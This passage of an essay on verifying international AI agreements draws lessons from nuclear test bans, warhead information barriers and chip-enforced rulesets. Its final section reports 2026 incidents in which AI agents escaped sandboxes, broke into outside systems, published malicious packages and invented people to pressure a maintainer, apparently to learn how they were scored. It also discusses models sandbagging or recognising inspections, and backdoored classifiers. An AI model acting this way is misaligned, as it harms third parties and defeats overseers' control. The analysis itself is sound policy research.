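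Designers also can't predict a bomb's yield exactly, so an understanding attached to the treaty, known as the "whoops" clause, excuses one or two slight, unintentional breaches a year. A formal version of the clause would need a number for "slight".

Pentagon witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might really be 300, and described what the Soviet Union could gain from such tests. Van der Vink and Paine answer that a 300-kiloton test has only about one chance in 40 of reading 150 or less. If the errors are independent, the chance of two such tests both reading that low is about one in 1,600. Systematic error is worse than random error because it shifts every reading the same way, so more tests don't average it out.

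### Measuring each other's bombs

In the Joint Verification Experiment of August and September 1988, each government set off a nuclear explosion at its own test site and let the other measure it at close range. The American technique, CORRTEX, used an electrical cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable, and how fast it shortened indicated the yield. The Reagan administration had called this more accurate than seismology, but a one-metre error in the distance to the bomb shifts the estimate by about 50 kilotons for yields near the limit.

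For the Soviet explosion, American and Soviet instruments gave 115 and 122 kilotons, according to a press report that Sykes cites. For the American explosion, CORRTEX gave 155 to 163 kilotons, above the limit, while the Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismometers had given 140. The State Department declared that the test complied with the treaty. It was probably right, because the CORRTEX readings exceeded the limit by less than the method's stated error of 30 per cent, but the Soviet Union could have defended its own tests in the same way.

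The governments also exchanged the yields of five earlier tests at each site so that they could fit the formula to known explosions. Under the treaty's original protocol, they would share such data only after ratification, but American senators hesitated to ratify because they doubted the measurements. The exchange therefore came in 1988, more than twelve years after the limit took effect. Negotiators on AI could avoid this deadlock by exchanging calibration data before ratification.

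The Senate approved the treaty, with new verification rules, in September 1990, and it was ratified on 11 December. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the experiments for the ratification. Sykes later estimated that five Soviet tests after 1976 had yields of 157 to 170 kilotons. He judged them consistent with compliance, though he couldn't rule out breaches of 10 per cent or less.

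Better measurement may not have been the main reason for ratification. Van der Vink and Paine argue that opponents of a complete test ban exaggerated the uncertainty to delay it. They weren't neutral, since one of them worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had set up seismic stations in the Soviet Union and favoured a ban. But Frank Gaffney, who had recently left a senior Pentagon post, wrote in 1988 that officials who hoped to slow a ban regarded CORRTEX's limitations "as virtues". CORRTEX can only measure tests that the host announces, so it can't catch secret ones. A government that doesn't want an agreement can always find fault with a formula, and the same would be true of a compute limit.

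Calibration would be harder to keep up to date for AI, because the relation between electricity use and operations changes with each generation of chips. The rock under Kazakhstan doesn't change, so a good correction for it lasts. Stations around the world can also detect a 150-kiloton explosion without the host's help, but a training run produces no such signal abroad, so the rival has to rely on meters inside the building. One advantage of software is that a counter nobody has tampered with can be exact.

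### What "zero" means in the complete ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" instead of setting a numerical limit, but it does not define a nuclear explosion.

The United States reads the ban as "zero yield". In a nuclear chain reaction, each fission (the splitting of an atom) causes on average k further fissions. If k is below 1, the reaction is subcritical and dies out. If k is above 1, it is supercritical and grows. On the zero-yield reading, weapons laboratories may run subcritical experiments with plutonium but no supercritical ones, however small. As a formula:

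for every experiment e and every moment t, k(e, t) < 1.

"Zero" here means no self-sustaining reaction, because even a permitted experiment releases a little nuclear energy. If each fission causes 0.9 more on average (k = 0.9), a thousand initial fissions lead to ten thousand in all, since 1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10,000. A physicist could instead define an explosion by energy, for example as a nuclear release greater than the energy of the chemical explosive that squeezes the plutonium. An experiment that turned supercritical for an instant and released as much energy as a few grams of TNT would be banned under the first rule but allowed under the second.

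This may account for part of the American dispute with Russia. US compliance reports have accused Russia of supercritical tests (Hansler and Atwood, 2026, *US accuses China of secret nuclear test*). Moscow categorically denied a similar American accusation in 2019 (TASS, *US Department of State claims that Russia, China conducted nuclear tests*). If Russian officials had an energy threshold in mind, both the accusation and the denial could be true. But the denial may be false, or the American intelligence wrong, and the public record doesn't settle which.

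The dispute with China is over what it did. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, an American under secretary of state, said that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had prepared tests with yields in the hundreds of tons, which would be a breach under either definition. He said China used "decoupling", in which a large underground cavity muffles the shock. The Chinese embassy in Washington replied that China adheres to its testing moratorium. Rob Floyd, who heads the treaty's monitoring organisation, said that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test that day, but that it can detect only explosions of about 500 tonnes or more.

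Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, then said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 tremor near China's test site and that it was very likely a single explosion, according to Vesti.bg's *САЩ разкриват нови подробности за предполагаем таен китайски ядрен тест*. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, found no conclusive evidence for or against the claim in satellite images.

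Sykes's figures show how much the explosive yield inferred from such a tremor depends on the world model. For salt deposits north of the Caspian Sea, he estimated that a one-kiloton test in close contact with the rock produces magnitude 4.46, and a fully decoupled one 2.61. Extending his formula down to magnitude 2.75 gives a yield of about 7 tonnes for a bomb in contact with the rock and about 1,500 tonnes for a decoupled one. The rock at the Chinese site is different and the formula is unreliable for such small explosions, so neither figure is an estimate of what happened there. But assuming that a cavity fully decoupled the explosion raises the calculated yield more than two hundredfold, and the tremor alone doesn't show whether the explosion was nuclear.

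The dispute now threatens the testing moratorium itself. In late 2025 Donald Trump called for American tests to resume "on an equal basis", and Vladimir Putin said that Russia would keep its obligations until another country tested. Yeaw argued that America will be at an intolerable disadvantage if it holds to "zero means zero" while rivals can run tests it can't detect. The treaty's procedures for resolving suspicions can't be used, because the treaty is not in force. Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reports that 179 countries had ratified it by September 2026. The United States and China have not, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. American scientists trying to improve detection blew up a tunnel with conventional explosives to imitate a decoupled test, as Trevithick reported in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*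 (2026).

Banning all nuclear tests, instead of setting a threshold, shifted the argument from the formula to the meaning of "explosion" and to events below the detection limit. The rule against copying an AI system without human approval also sets a limit of zero. It is easier to check than a test ban on monitored machines, where a log records even a single forbidden copy, but harder on unmonitored machines, where starting a copy produces no signal like the tremor from an explosion.

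### Yes-or-no questions about plutonium

From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, worked on a way to confirm that a sealed container held plutonium from weapons. Raw measurements would have shown details of how the weapons were made to inspectors, many of them from countries without nuclear weapons. The three parties planned instead to measure a few attributes behind an information barrier, a layer of electronics or software that hides the data and shows only whether each attribute passes or fails.

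Two typical attributes are a low ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 and a mass above some threshold. Both rest on physics that all the parties know. Bomb designers want little plutonium-240, and fuel that has spent years in a power reactor contains much more of it, so the ratio separates weapons material from most reactor material. Detectors measure the ratio from gamma rays and use neutrons to help determine the mass. Roughly speaking, each gram of plutonium-240 emits about a thousand neutrons a second. If a detector counts 200,000 a second, the container holds about 200 grams of plutonium-240. If that is 6 per cent of the plutonium, the total is about 3.3 kilograms, and at 5 per cent it would be 4 kilograms. As with seismic magnitude, the result depends on a second number, in this case the plutonium-240 share, but here neither side needs to reveal it because the box does the arithmetic.

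The thresholds have to be broad enough to hide classified information, as *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) explains. If the real mass were 4 kilograms and the threshold 2, inspectors would learn from a pass only that the mass is at least 2. The threshold also has to be fixed, because inspectors who could reset it after every measurement could halve the range of possible masses each time. Eight measurements would narrow a range of 8 kilograms to about 31 grams. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) points out that even a list of fixed attributes may be sensitive, because the parties must choose attributes that fit real warheads.

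Such questions suited both sides because the answers revealed little but still supported a useful conclusion. However, any lump of plutonium with the right ratio and enough mass would pass, whether or not it came from a warhead. This matters little if the aim is to put weapons-grade plutonium out of military use, but a state that had promised to dismantle warheads could submit spare plutonium and keep the warheads.

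The system never entered routine use, most likely because no treaty required it. Boris Yeltsin and Bill Clinton, under whom the work began, had also left office by 2002, and their successors had less reason to finish it. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) notes that American and Russian agreements have mostly limited missiles, bombers and submarines, and that the methods for checking these can't monitor warheads directly. Missiles are a fairly good proxy for the ability to strike, and inspectors can count them without learning how a warhead works. A compute limit is also a proxy, and this history suggests that states will choose a proxy they can count over a direct measurement that could expose their secrets.

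Treaties also made the proxies easier to count. Some required states to display missiles to inspectors or satellites, or to make regulated items visibly different from others, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). START I (1991) banned encrypting the data that missiles transmit during test flights. An AI agreement could similarly require standard logs or particular chips, but companies that need encryption to protect their models from theft would not accept a ban on it.

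### Proving things about the box

An information barrier creates a problem of trust that will be familiar from AI. The host fears that the box will leak secrets, and the inspector fears that the host has rigged it to show a pass. Part of the host's requirement can be written as a formula. Let x and y be any two sets of measurements, and let "display" include the moment at which the lights come on:

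if x and y give the same answers on every attribute, then display(x) = display(y).

Computer scientists call this non-interference. It is not a safety property in the strict sense, because no single record shows a breach. Suppose the box takes a fifth of a second longer to show a pass when the mass is above 3 kilograms. Each inspection would look normal, and inspectors could find the leak only by comparing two containers. A proof can rule out such a leak for every pair of measurements.

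Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), which makes the country's warheads, has worked on formal methods for this kind of equipment. *Hardware Verification and Beyond* (Evans and Ifill, 2006) describes how AWE had already used a method called B on hardware. In B, engineers develop a design from a mathematical specification in steps that they prove correct. Britain and Norway also ran a joint project on checking the dismantling of warheads, which they described to other governments in *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010). According to the UK government, the project included exercises in 2008 and 2009 in which teams of hosts and inspectors agreed on access and then monitored the dismantling of a notional warhead. In 2015 an AWE researcher described one way formal methods could help verify the software for such monitoring.

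In *An in-depth case study*, Beaumont, Day and colleagues from AWE and Imperial College London modelled a whole inspection with an information barrier, not just the software, as a network of probabilities. They analysed it with a solver that can handle formulas about numbers, which lets analysts check whether any plausible values for the unknowns would reverse a conclusion. This is a useful precedent for AI inspections, where each side would be equally uncertain about the other's hidden chips. In the United States, *Formal Methods for Provably Secure Software and Firmware* (Whyatt, Powers and colleagues, 2024) describes a search for tools that arms controllers could use. The search considered ease of use and long-term availability, since a proof checker has to keep working for the life of a treaty, which could be thirty years.

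None of this proves that the physical device matches the one in the proof. In an American and British exercise in 2010 and 2011, small disruptions shook participants' confidence in the process, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*. One response is to remove the software. In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) built a proof-of-concept circuit from separate analog components. It counts neutrons only in chosen energy ranges, so it never records the full spectrum. Inspectors can examine such components far more easily than a program.

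Inspectors of AI can't avoid using software, because they are inspecting software. They could still use an information barrier, with a sealed computer that runs an agreed check on a rival's model and reports only whether it passed. A leak would be more serious than in a warhead inspection, because leaked weights are the entire model, while a leaked neutron measurement is only a clue to a warhead's design. A developer can also train a model to recognise the test, so the model could behave differently under inspection, whereas plutonium gives off the same radiation whoever is measuring it.

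## Designs for writing, checking and amending a shared specification

The 150-kiloton limit has never needed revision, even as bomb designs improved. A compute limit would need frequent revision because developers keep finding ways to do more with fewer operations. Two states that agreed on a formula would therefore also have to agree on who may revise it, how quickly, and what applies while they argue.

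### Rules built into the chip

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) covers designs for a shared specification in the most detail. It builds on a chip design by Petrie and colleagues that puts each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, "guarantee" processor. This processor handles everything that goes to and from the AI chip and can sign statements about it. States could use such chips in two kinds of agreement.

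In a verification-based agreement, states use the chips only to show each other that they are keeping the agreed rules. A state that breaks the rules or stops reporting can expect the others to retaliate, probably by dropping the rules too. In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips also enforce the rules. For example, the guarantee processor might block any training run above a compute threshold unless the model passes certain safety checks.

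Reporting and enforcement by chips both need a shared formula, but mistakes in it have different consequences. If the formula wrongly flags a hospital's computing job, diplomats can sort out a mistaken report by phone, whereas a rule built into every chip stops the job until the parties agree on a correction.

Aarne and Petrie doubt that chips could enforce every rule that states might want. A rule enforced entirely on the chip would need a program that could tell whether a computation was dangerous, but misuse often depends on what somebody later does with the result. They suggest combining a few outright bans with shared test results for other powerful models. The compute limit and the replication rule fit this scheme best. For replication, Petrie and colleagues propose encrypting a model's weights so that only particular other chips can decrypt them, so the hardware would hold the list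 of permitted machines.

### Changing the rules

Aarne and Petrie start from a simple procedure. A few approvers, probably major states or blocs, each hold a cryptographic key, and chips accept a new ruleset only if every approver has signed it. Each version expires after, say, three months, and a chip without a valid version locks. If the approvers can't agree on a new version, some fraction of them, such as a majority, can extend the old one.

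**Consensus and supermajorities.** Unanimity protects each approver from rules aimed at it, but it also lets the approver least worried about AI decide how strict the rules are. A supermajority would avoid this, but few major states would accept one that could outvote them. Suppose a new ruleset needs 7 votes out of 10, the United States and China have 3 each, and four other states have 1 each. China and the four have exactly 7 votes, so they could pass rules that slow down a type of chip used mainly by American companies. The United States would need a fourth vote to block this, and China would want one too. Both would then have a veto again, which Aarne and Petrie expect major states to bargain for.

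**Expiry.** If rulesets don't expire, a state could sign a stricter one and leave the old one on its own chips. If they do expire, any approver can threaten to let everyone's chips lock by refusing to sign a new version, and an approver that had secretly found a way round the locks on its own chips would have a strong incentive to do it. Letting a single approver extend an old version removes that threat, but a state could then approve the stricter rules in public, extend the old ones in secret, and run some of its data centres on those. Chips can report which version they are running, but a government could claim that chips that didn't report were lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's key in a device that numbers everything it signs, so that the approver can't approve two conflicting versions.

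Chips whose rules expire could fall back to a restrictive baseline instead of locking. This baseline would always allow small clusters with slow outside connections, and perhaps jobs that the approvers had permanently cleared. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights, because no later ruleset could take it away. They think it would be very hard to build into early versions of the chips.

Aarne and Petrie describe a ratchet that lets rules become more permissive but not stricter. It is easy to build because, if updates are optional, chip owners will install only those that give them more freedom. It would suit a world in which states, frightened by a major accident, banned nearly all large computing jobs and then allowed them again type by type. But Aarne and Petrie concede that better algorithms could make even jobs below the original threshold dangerous, and this ratchet would leave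 no way to lower the threshold.

A limit that could only be tightened would solve that problem, but nobody could undo a mistake. A possible compromise is to lower the limit on a schedule. If the number of operations needed for a given ability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, the formula could set the limit at 10²⁴ ÷ 3ᵗ operations after t years, which would cut it by about 24 per cent with each three-month update. The parties would need to sign again only if the trend changed.

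Much of the bargaining power in any of these arrangements depends on what happens when nobody agrees:

| If the approvers can't agree on new rules | What applies | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Rules never expire | The old limit, which weakens as methods improve | Whoever wants looser rules |
| Rules expire and chips lock | No AI computing on these chips | Whoever needs the chips least, or can get round the lock |
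| A majority can extend the old rules | The old limit, if a majority wants it | The majority |
| Rules expire and chips drop to a baseline | Small clusters and cleared jobs only | Whoever wants AI development to slow down |

### Whether either side would defect

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model of two rival states to test critics' claim that each side of an AI agreement would be too tempted to cheat. If both states keep the agreement, each gets a value of 1. If one breaks it, the other finds out and both race. The race ends in catastrophe with probability p, in which case both get 0. Otherwise, the winner gets W and the loser gets 0, and the state that broke the agreement wins with probability q. The expected value of breaking the agreement is therefore W × (1 − p) × q, and a state does better to keep the agreement as long as this is below 1.

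Aarne and Petrie take W = 1.5 and p = 0.1 as reasonable values. Suppose the other side would detect cheating fairly soon, so that a cheater's chance of winning is only 60 per cent. Defecting is then worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.81, less than the 1 that comes from staying. If a state could hide its project long enough to have an 80 per cent chance, defecting would be worth 1.08 and it would cheat. The break-even point is 74 per cent. The table shows the value of defecting for other cases, all with p = 0.1:

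| Value of winning (W) | q = 0.5 | q = 0.6 | q = 0.7 | q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| 1.5 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 1.08 | 1.26 | 1.44 |

The result depends more on W than on p, the risk of catastrophe. Doubling p to 0.2 raises the break-even point from 74 to 83 per cent, while raising W from 1.5 to 2 lowers it to 56 per cent. W is close to 1 for a state that is content with what it has, and could be anywhere from 2 to 10 for one that values every extra resource equally. Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 as a compromise, so the agreement's stability depends on a guess about governments' ambitions.

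Aarne and Petrie also assume a state would mind losing the race as much as a catastrophe. They admit this is unrealistic, since states would rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the break-even point would fall to about 68 per cent. They also treat cheating as all or nothing and assume any detected cheating ends the agreement, whereas real governments would have to decide how to respond to a refused inspection or a few missing chips.

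Getting both states to sign the agreement is harder than getting them to keep it, because one starts ahead. With the standard values, a state whose lead gives it an 80 per cent chance of winning would get a payoff of 1.08 from racing. It would join only if it estimated the risk of catastrophe at more than about 17 per cent, or if the other side offered concessions worth more than the difference in payoff.

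Aarne and Petrie conclude that verification alone would probably be more stable than a shared ruleset. If one state cheats on a verification agreement, the other can respond immediately with its own unrestricted chips, which keeps q close to one half. A state that secretly cracked a shared ruleset would be racing against a rival whose chips were still locked. But if a verification agreement collapses, both sides have many unrestricted chips ready for a race. In either case, q, the model's most important number, depends mainly on how soon the other side notices the cheating. That depends on the quality of inspections and intelligence, which a proof can't supply.

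### Who may change the number

Published treaty drafts put the specification in a text, rather than in hardware, so that officials can amend it. The draft by Scher and colleagues gives control of this text to an Executive Council that at first consists only of the United States and China. A technical body proposes changes to the 10²⁴ limit and the lower thresholds, and either country can veto them. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. According to MIRI, fundamental changes need consensus in the Council, and the parties review the whole agreement every three years.

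*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the same thresholds but has a council of 15: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. If the council can't reach consensus on a threshold change within 24 hours, a majority of those present and voting decides. Since ten members make a quorum, six votes could change the compute limit even if the United States and China both objected. The two-member council looks much more likely to get American and Chinese signatures, though it leaves every other country under a limit that two rivals control.

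An emergency change would also cause trouble for a formula. Suppose a developer has permission for a run of 8 × 10²³ operations and has done 5 × 10²³ when the limit drops to 3 × 10²³. If the rule is that no model's total may ever exceed the current limit, the developer is in breach without having done anything. If the limit in force when a run starts applies until it ends, developers will hurry to start large runs whenever they expect a cut. A better rule covers each operation:

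no operation at time t may go into model m if it brings the total for m above L(t), the limit at that time.

The developer would then have to pause but would not have broken the rule, and could resume if the emergency limit lapsed.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a softer treaty that would let developers train above a compute threshold, but only under strict oversight, with audits of their models, security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would run the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

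"No training step takes place while a pause order is in force" is a safety property. Deciding when to issue the order requires judgement, though, and Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that researchers don't yet know how to make tests of AI models reliable or comprehensive. Their paper lists safety institutes or similar bodies in Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. China would presumably want its own institute in the network before it let the others pause a Chinese project.

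Their review of earlier proposals shows wide disagreement even among authors who all want a treaty. The suggested thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference, and the suggested timetables for revising them range from once a year to every couple of months.

### When the limits would end

States will be more willing to accept a limit if they know how it ends. Finke looked at eight groups of international agreements, including START, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris Agreement, and found none that specifies the conditions under which its purpose is fulfilled and it can lapse. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied member can leave.

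He assesses possible conditions for relaxing a compute limit by four criteria: how accurately they track the danger, how easily the parties can verify them, how much sovereignty they preserve, and whether they have precedents. A fixed end date is trivial to verify but doesn't indicate whether AI has become safe. Progress in safety research tracks the danger much better, but the parties could argue about whether it has happened.

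Such progress could take the form of AI with provable guarantees. Finke suggests that the condition might require methods for building a class of provably safe systems that yield a significant fraction of the economic benefits of unrestricted AI. One alternative is a system that skilled attackers can't break. In the test he cites, attackers spent 3,000 hours on a model and none got it to answer all ten forbidden requests, but when the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people managed it within five days. Another is a model whose answers researchers can explain completely through a list of understandable features.

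A proof is the easiest of these to check, but the parties would still have to agree on what it must prove. With current methods, engineers could probably prove that a data centre never exceeds its cap on outgoing data, but that would be no reason to let anyone train a far more powerful model. A proof that a system never causes serious harm would be a good reason, but it would require defining harm, which narrow specifications are meant to avoid. Finke also warns that companies with money at stake would work hard to meet any condition, whatever its purpose. They would obviously prefer a property that is easy to prove.

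Finke doesn't recommend any particular safety condition. He proposes a fixed term of five years, which would give the new organisation time to draft the conditions. If the parties couldn't agree on them by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A party that withdrew early would have to give four months' notice. That is roughly the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre, and Finke wants members to be able to react in time if an outsider starts building one. The MIRI draft requires twelve months' notice. During that time its technical body may act to make the departing state unable to pursue superintelligence, so few governments would regard the withdrawal clause as a real right to leave.

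### Distrust of a rival's specification

A state that can check a rival's proof may still suspect the rival's specification. The best-known cases of such suspicion come from cryptography. Aarne and Petrie mention the speculation that America's National Security Agency (NSA) deliberately weakened two American standards: the DES cipher, from the 1970s, and Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that the American standards institute adopted in 2006.

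The Dual_EC standard included two constants without a convincing account of where they came from. A toy version shows why this matters. It uses the constants 5 and 10, and all its arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 23. The generator holds a secret number r, publishes 5ʳ as its "random" output and uses 10ʳ as its next secret. If r is 7, the output is 17 and the next secret is 14. With numbers hundreds of digits long, an outsider who saw the output could not work out the next secret. But whoever chose the constants may have picked them so that 10 = 5³ (125 leaves a remainder of 10). That person can cube the output to get the next secret (17³ = 4,913, which leaves a remainder of 14) and then predict every later number the generator produces.

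The real method used points on a curve instead of powers, but the trick was the same. Two Microsoft researchers pointed it out in 2007. Nobody outside the NSA could tell whether the agency knew the hidden relation. Edward Snowden's leaks strengthened the suspicion that it did, and the standards institute dropped the method in 2014. Engineers could have proved that a program followed the Dual_EC standard exactly, and any correct proof checker would have accepted the proof, because the suspected weakness was in the specification itself.

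The affair made it harder for the NSA to get its other specifications accepted. In 2018 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) refused to add two NSA ciphers, Simon and Speck, to its general list of lightweight ciphers. Experts from friendly countries, including Germany, Japan and Israel, were among those with doubts. Public research had found no practical way to break the full ciphers, but critics thought the agency had explained too little about its design choices. If American allies were this wary of a short, fully public algorithm, China would probably be at least as wary of an American specification for AI, and the United States would probably be just as wary of a Chinese one.

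Suspicion can also be mistaken. For years, people wondered why the NSA had changed some of the tables in DES. Around 1990, academics discovered a new way of attacking ciphers, and the changed tables turned out to resist it.

#### Remedies

Aarne and Petrie describe three ways to build trust in a shared design, and all of them apply to specifications as well:

- **Open review.** Experts from every side examine the design, and its authors have to justify each choice. Aarne and Petrie point to open projects such as seL4, an operating-system kernel with a formal proof of correctness.
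- **Joint design.** The parties write the specification together from the start, so that a choice nobody can justify stands out. For constants like those in Dual_EC there is a simple method: each side commits to a random number in a sealed message, both open the messages, and they use the sum.
- **Duplicate components.** Each bloc builds its own guarantee processor to the same specification, and all data passes through both. If their outputs differ, the device locks. Neither bloc can then use a backdoor in its own part, and other countries can trust the device as long as the two blocs don't collude. Aarne and Petrie hope that the extra cost would be small, perhaps a rise from 5 to 10 per cent of the price of the chip.

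The same goes for proof checkers. If every certificate has to pass both governments' checkers, a bug or backdoor in one would show up as a disagreement between the two.

Open review works well for a short formula and much less well for an AI model. If one side supplied the classifier that keeps weapons knowledge out of training data, its millions of parameters could hide a backdoor, as the constants in Dual_EC could, but even an honest supplier would be unable to explain the parameters. The supplier could train the classifier to pass any document that contained a certain odd phrase. It would be safer for each side to supply a classifier and for every document to have to pass both.

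None of these remedies does much to make the world model accurate. Two independent checkers will both accept a certificate that rests on a false list of chips, because both read the same list. Two guarantee processors will produce matching counts that leave out any building where neither is installed. Aarne and Petrie note that engineers can't verify tamper-proof enclosures as formally as software or chip logic. For the physical side, Aarne and Petrie rely on inspectors at the factories, a registry of chips and data centres, and intelligence agencies looking for hidden ones.

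Testing a sample of finished chips helps most when breaking a rule would take many rigged chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest examining about one chip in a thousand, which would give testers a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one of 1,000 rigged chips. To break a limit of 10²⁶ operations within a hundred days, a cheat would need nearly 12,000 rigged chips as fast as Nvidia's H100, and testers would almost certainly find one. For a limit of 10²⁴, about 120 would be enough and the chance of catching one falls to 11 per cent, so stricter limits need far more testing. Stealing a model's weights might take only one rigged chip, which testers would have one chance in a thousand of catching.

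### Bargaining when the parties expect different things

Rivals who trust the specification may still disagree about how dangerous AI is, and so about where to set the limit. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, studied the related problem of how a single AI system should act for two people with different goals and expectations. The economist John Harsanyi had earlier proved that when people share the same expectations, any arrangement that can't be improved for one without hurting the other amounts to giving each person's wishes a fixed weight. Desai, Critch and Russell showed that when expectations differ, the weights should shift over time toward whoever predicted events better.

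Suppose state A thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that, within a year, a model trained below the limit will pass an agreed test of dangerous hacking skill. State B puts the chance at 10 per cent. The two states start with equal weight in setting the next limit. If a model passes, the weights become 60 to 10, which gives A about 86 per cent of the say. If none does, they become 40 to 90, which gives B about 69 per cent. By its own forecast, each state expects to end up with about 64 per cent on average, so both prefer this to an even split.

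A treaty could do this with a conditional clause. If A wants a limit of 10²³ and B wants 10²⁵, they could start at 10²⁴ and agree now to reset the limit a year later using a weighted average of the two exponents. The limit would fall to about 2 × 10²³ if a model passed the test and rise to about 2.4 × 10²⁴ if none did. The parties could write this into the formula and would not have to negotiate again.

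Desai, Critch and Russell tested their idea on a simple program in a simple environment, but governments are less compliant than programs. A state that lost the bet might leave the agreement. Each side could also try to influence the outcome, B by training its models to fail the test and A by making sure that one passed. The clause would need a trigger that neither side could easily fake, and tests of AI abilities are poor candidates because Petrie and colleagues regard detecting deliberate underperformance as a hard open problem. The clause also works only for disagreements about facts, because the weights would never change if A and B agreed on the odds but wanted different things.

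The main public effort to build tools for AI proofs is the Safeguarded AI programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). An archived call on its *Safeguarded AI* page invited teams from economics, law and the social and political sciences to work on governing these AI systems through "representative processes of collective deliberation and decision making". In April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), the programme had £59 million and nine teams working on quantitative safety guarantees for uses such as infrastructure, health care and manufacturing. One Oxford team set out to write safety specifications for AI that coordinates electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries on the power grid.

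In November 2025, ARIA cancelled funding for specialised AI systems that would use the programme's tools and put the effort into the mathematical tools, with cybersecurity as the main application. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier AI had advanced so fast that paying for such systems no longer made sense. Nora Ammann, a coauthor of the chip study by Petrie and colleagues, has since become director, and Dalrymple is now an adviser.

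Better tools would help rival states by making certificates easier to produce for any property they agreed on. But the applications ARIA has funded are within one country, where a regulator can choose the specification for a power grid and change it when it turns out to be wrong.

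## Which risks narrow specifications would leave out

In 2026, AI agents took unauthorised action against other people's computers in several incidents, the earliest in April. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have published accounts of what their agents did. The incidents are a useful test of the three candidate rules because nobody chose them with the rules in mind. A rule could have prevented an incident that did not break it, so each incident needs checking both for whether it broke the rule and for whether the rule would have prevented it.

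### What the agents did

In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to have no internet access and no contact with one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they got around both barriers through an internal service that supplied software packages. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, and about a week later took administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

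METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, led an outside investigation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how OpenAI would score their answers.

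Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a search of 141,006 of the company's own test runs and describes six in which Claude models got into the real systems of three organisations. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a contractor had left the connection open. In one run, a model published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems.

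The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behaviour in a hacking exercise run 122 times. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 actions outside the exercise across 10 of the runs, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Australia also says that an OpenAI agent breached a government health-data portal there.

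A training limit of 10²⁴ operations would almost certainly have forbidden the model that led the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol without giving an operation count, but even DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. But OpenAI would have broken the limit during training, and the attack would have added nothing to the total. The agents also pooled the computing power of separate tests, which a training limit doesn't count.

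A softer rule requiring developers to have a signed test report before releasing a large model would have had no effect, because OpenAI never meant to release this model. All three published accounts also concern tests, which such a rule would require.

None of the incidents broke the replication rule. OpenAI reports no copying of model weights, and Anthropic states that Claude never tried to take its own weights. OpenAI's staff launched the tens of thousands of agents in its tests. If the rule required a separate signature for each copy, launching them in batches would have broken it, whether or not the agents attacked anybody. The accounts also don't mention biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons.

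| Incident | Compute limit of 10²⁴ | Replication rule | Weapons-knowledge rule | No unauthorised access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | Broken earlier, in training | Not broken | Not broken | Broken |
| Claude models in three organisations | Probably broken earlier, in training | Not broken | Not broken | Broken |
| UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs | Probably broken earlier, in training | Not broken | Not broken | Depends on what counts as access |
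| Australian health-data portal | Unclear | No sign of a breach | No sign of a breach | Broken, if Australia is right |

### A rule against unauthorised access

The scientists' red lines include cyberattacks, and the consultant Paul Triolo's suggested trigger for the US-China incident channel was unauthorised access by an agent. The rule could be:

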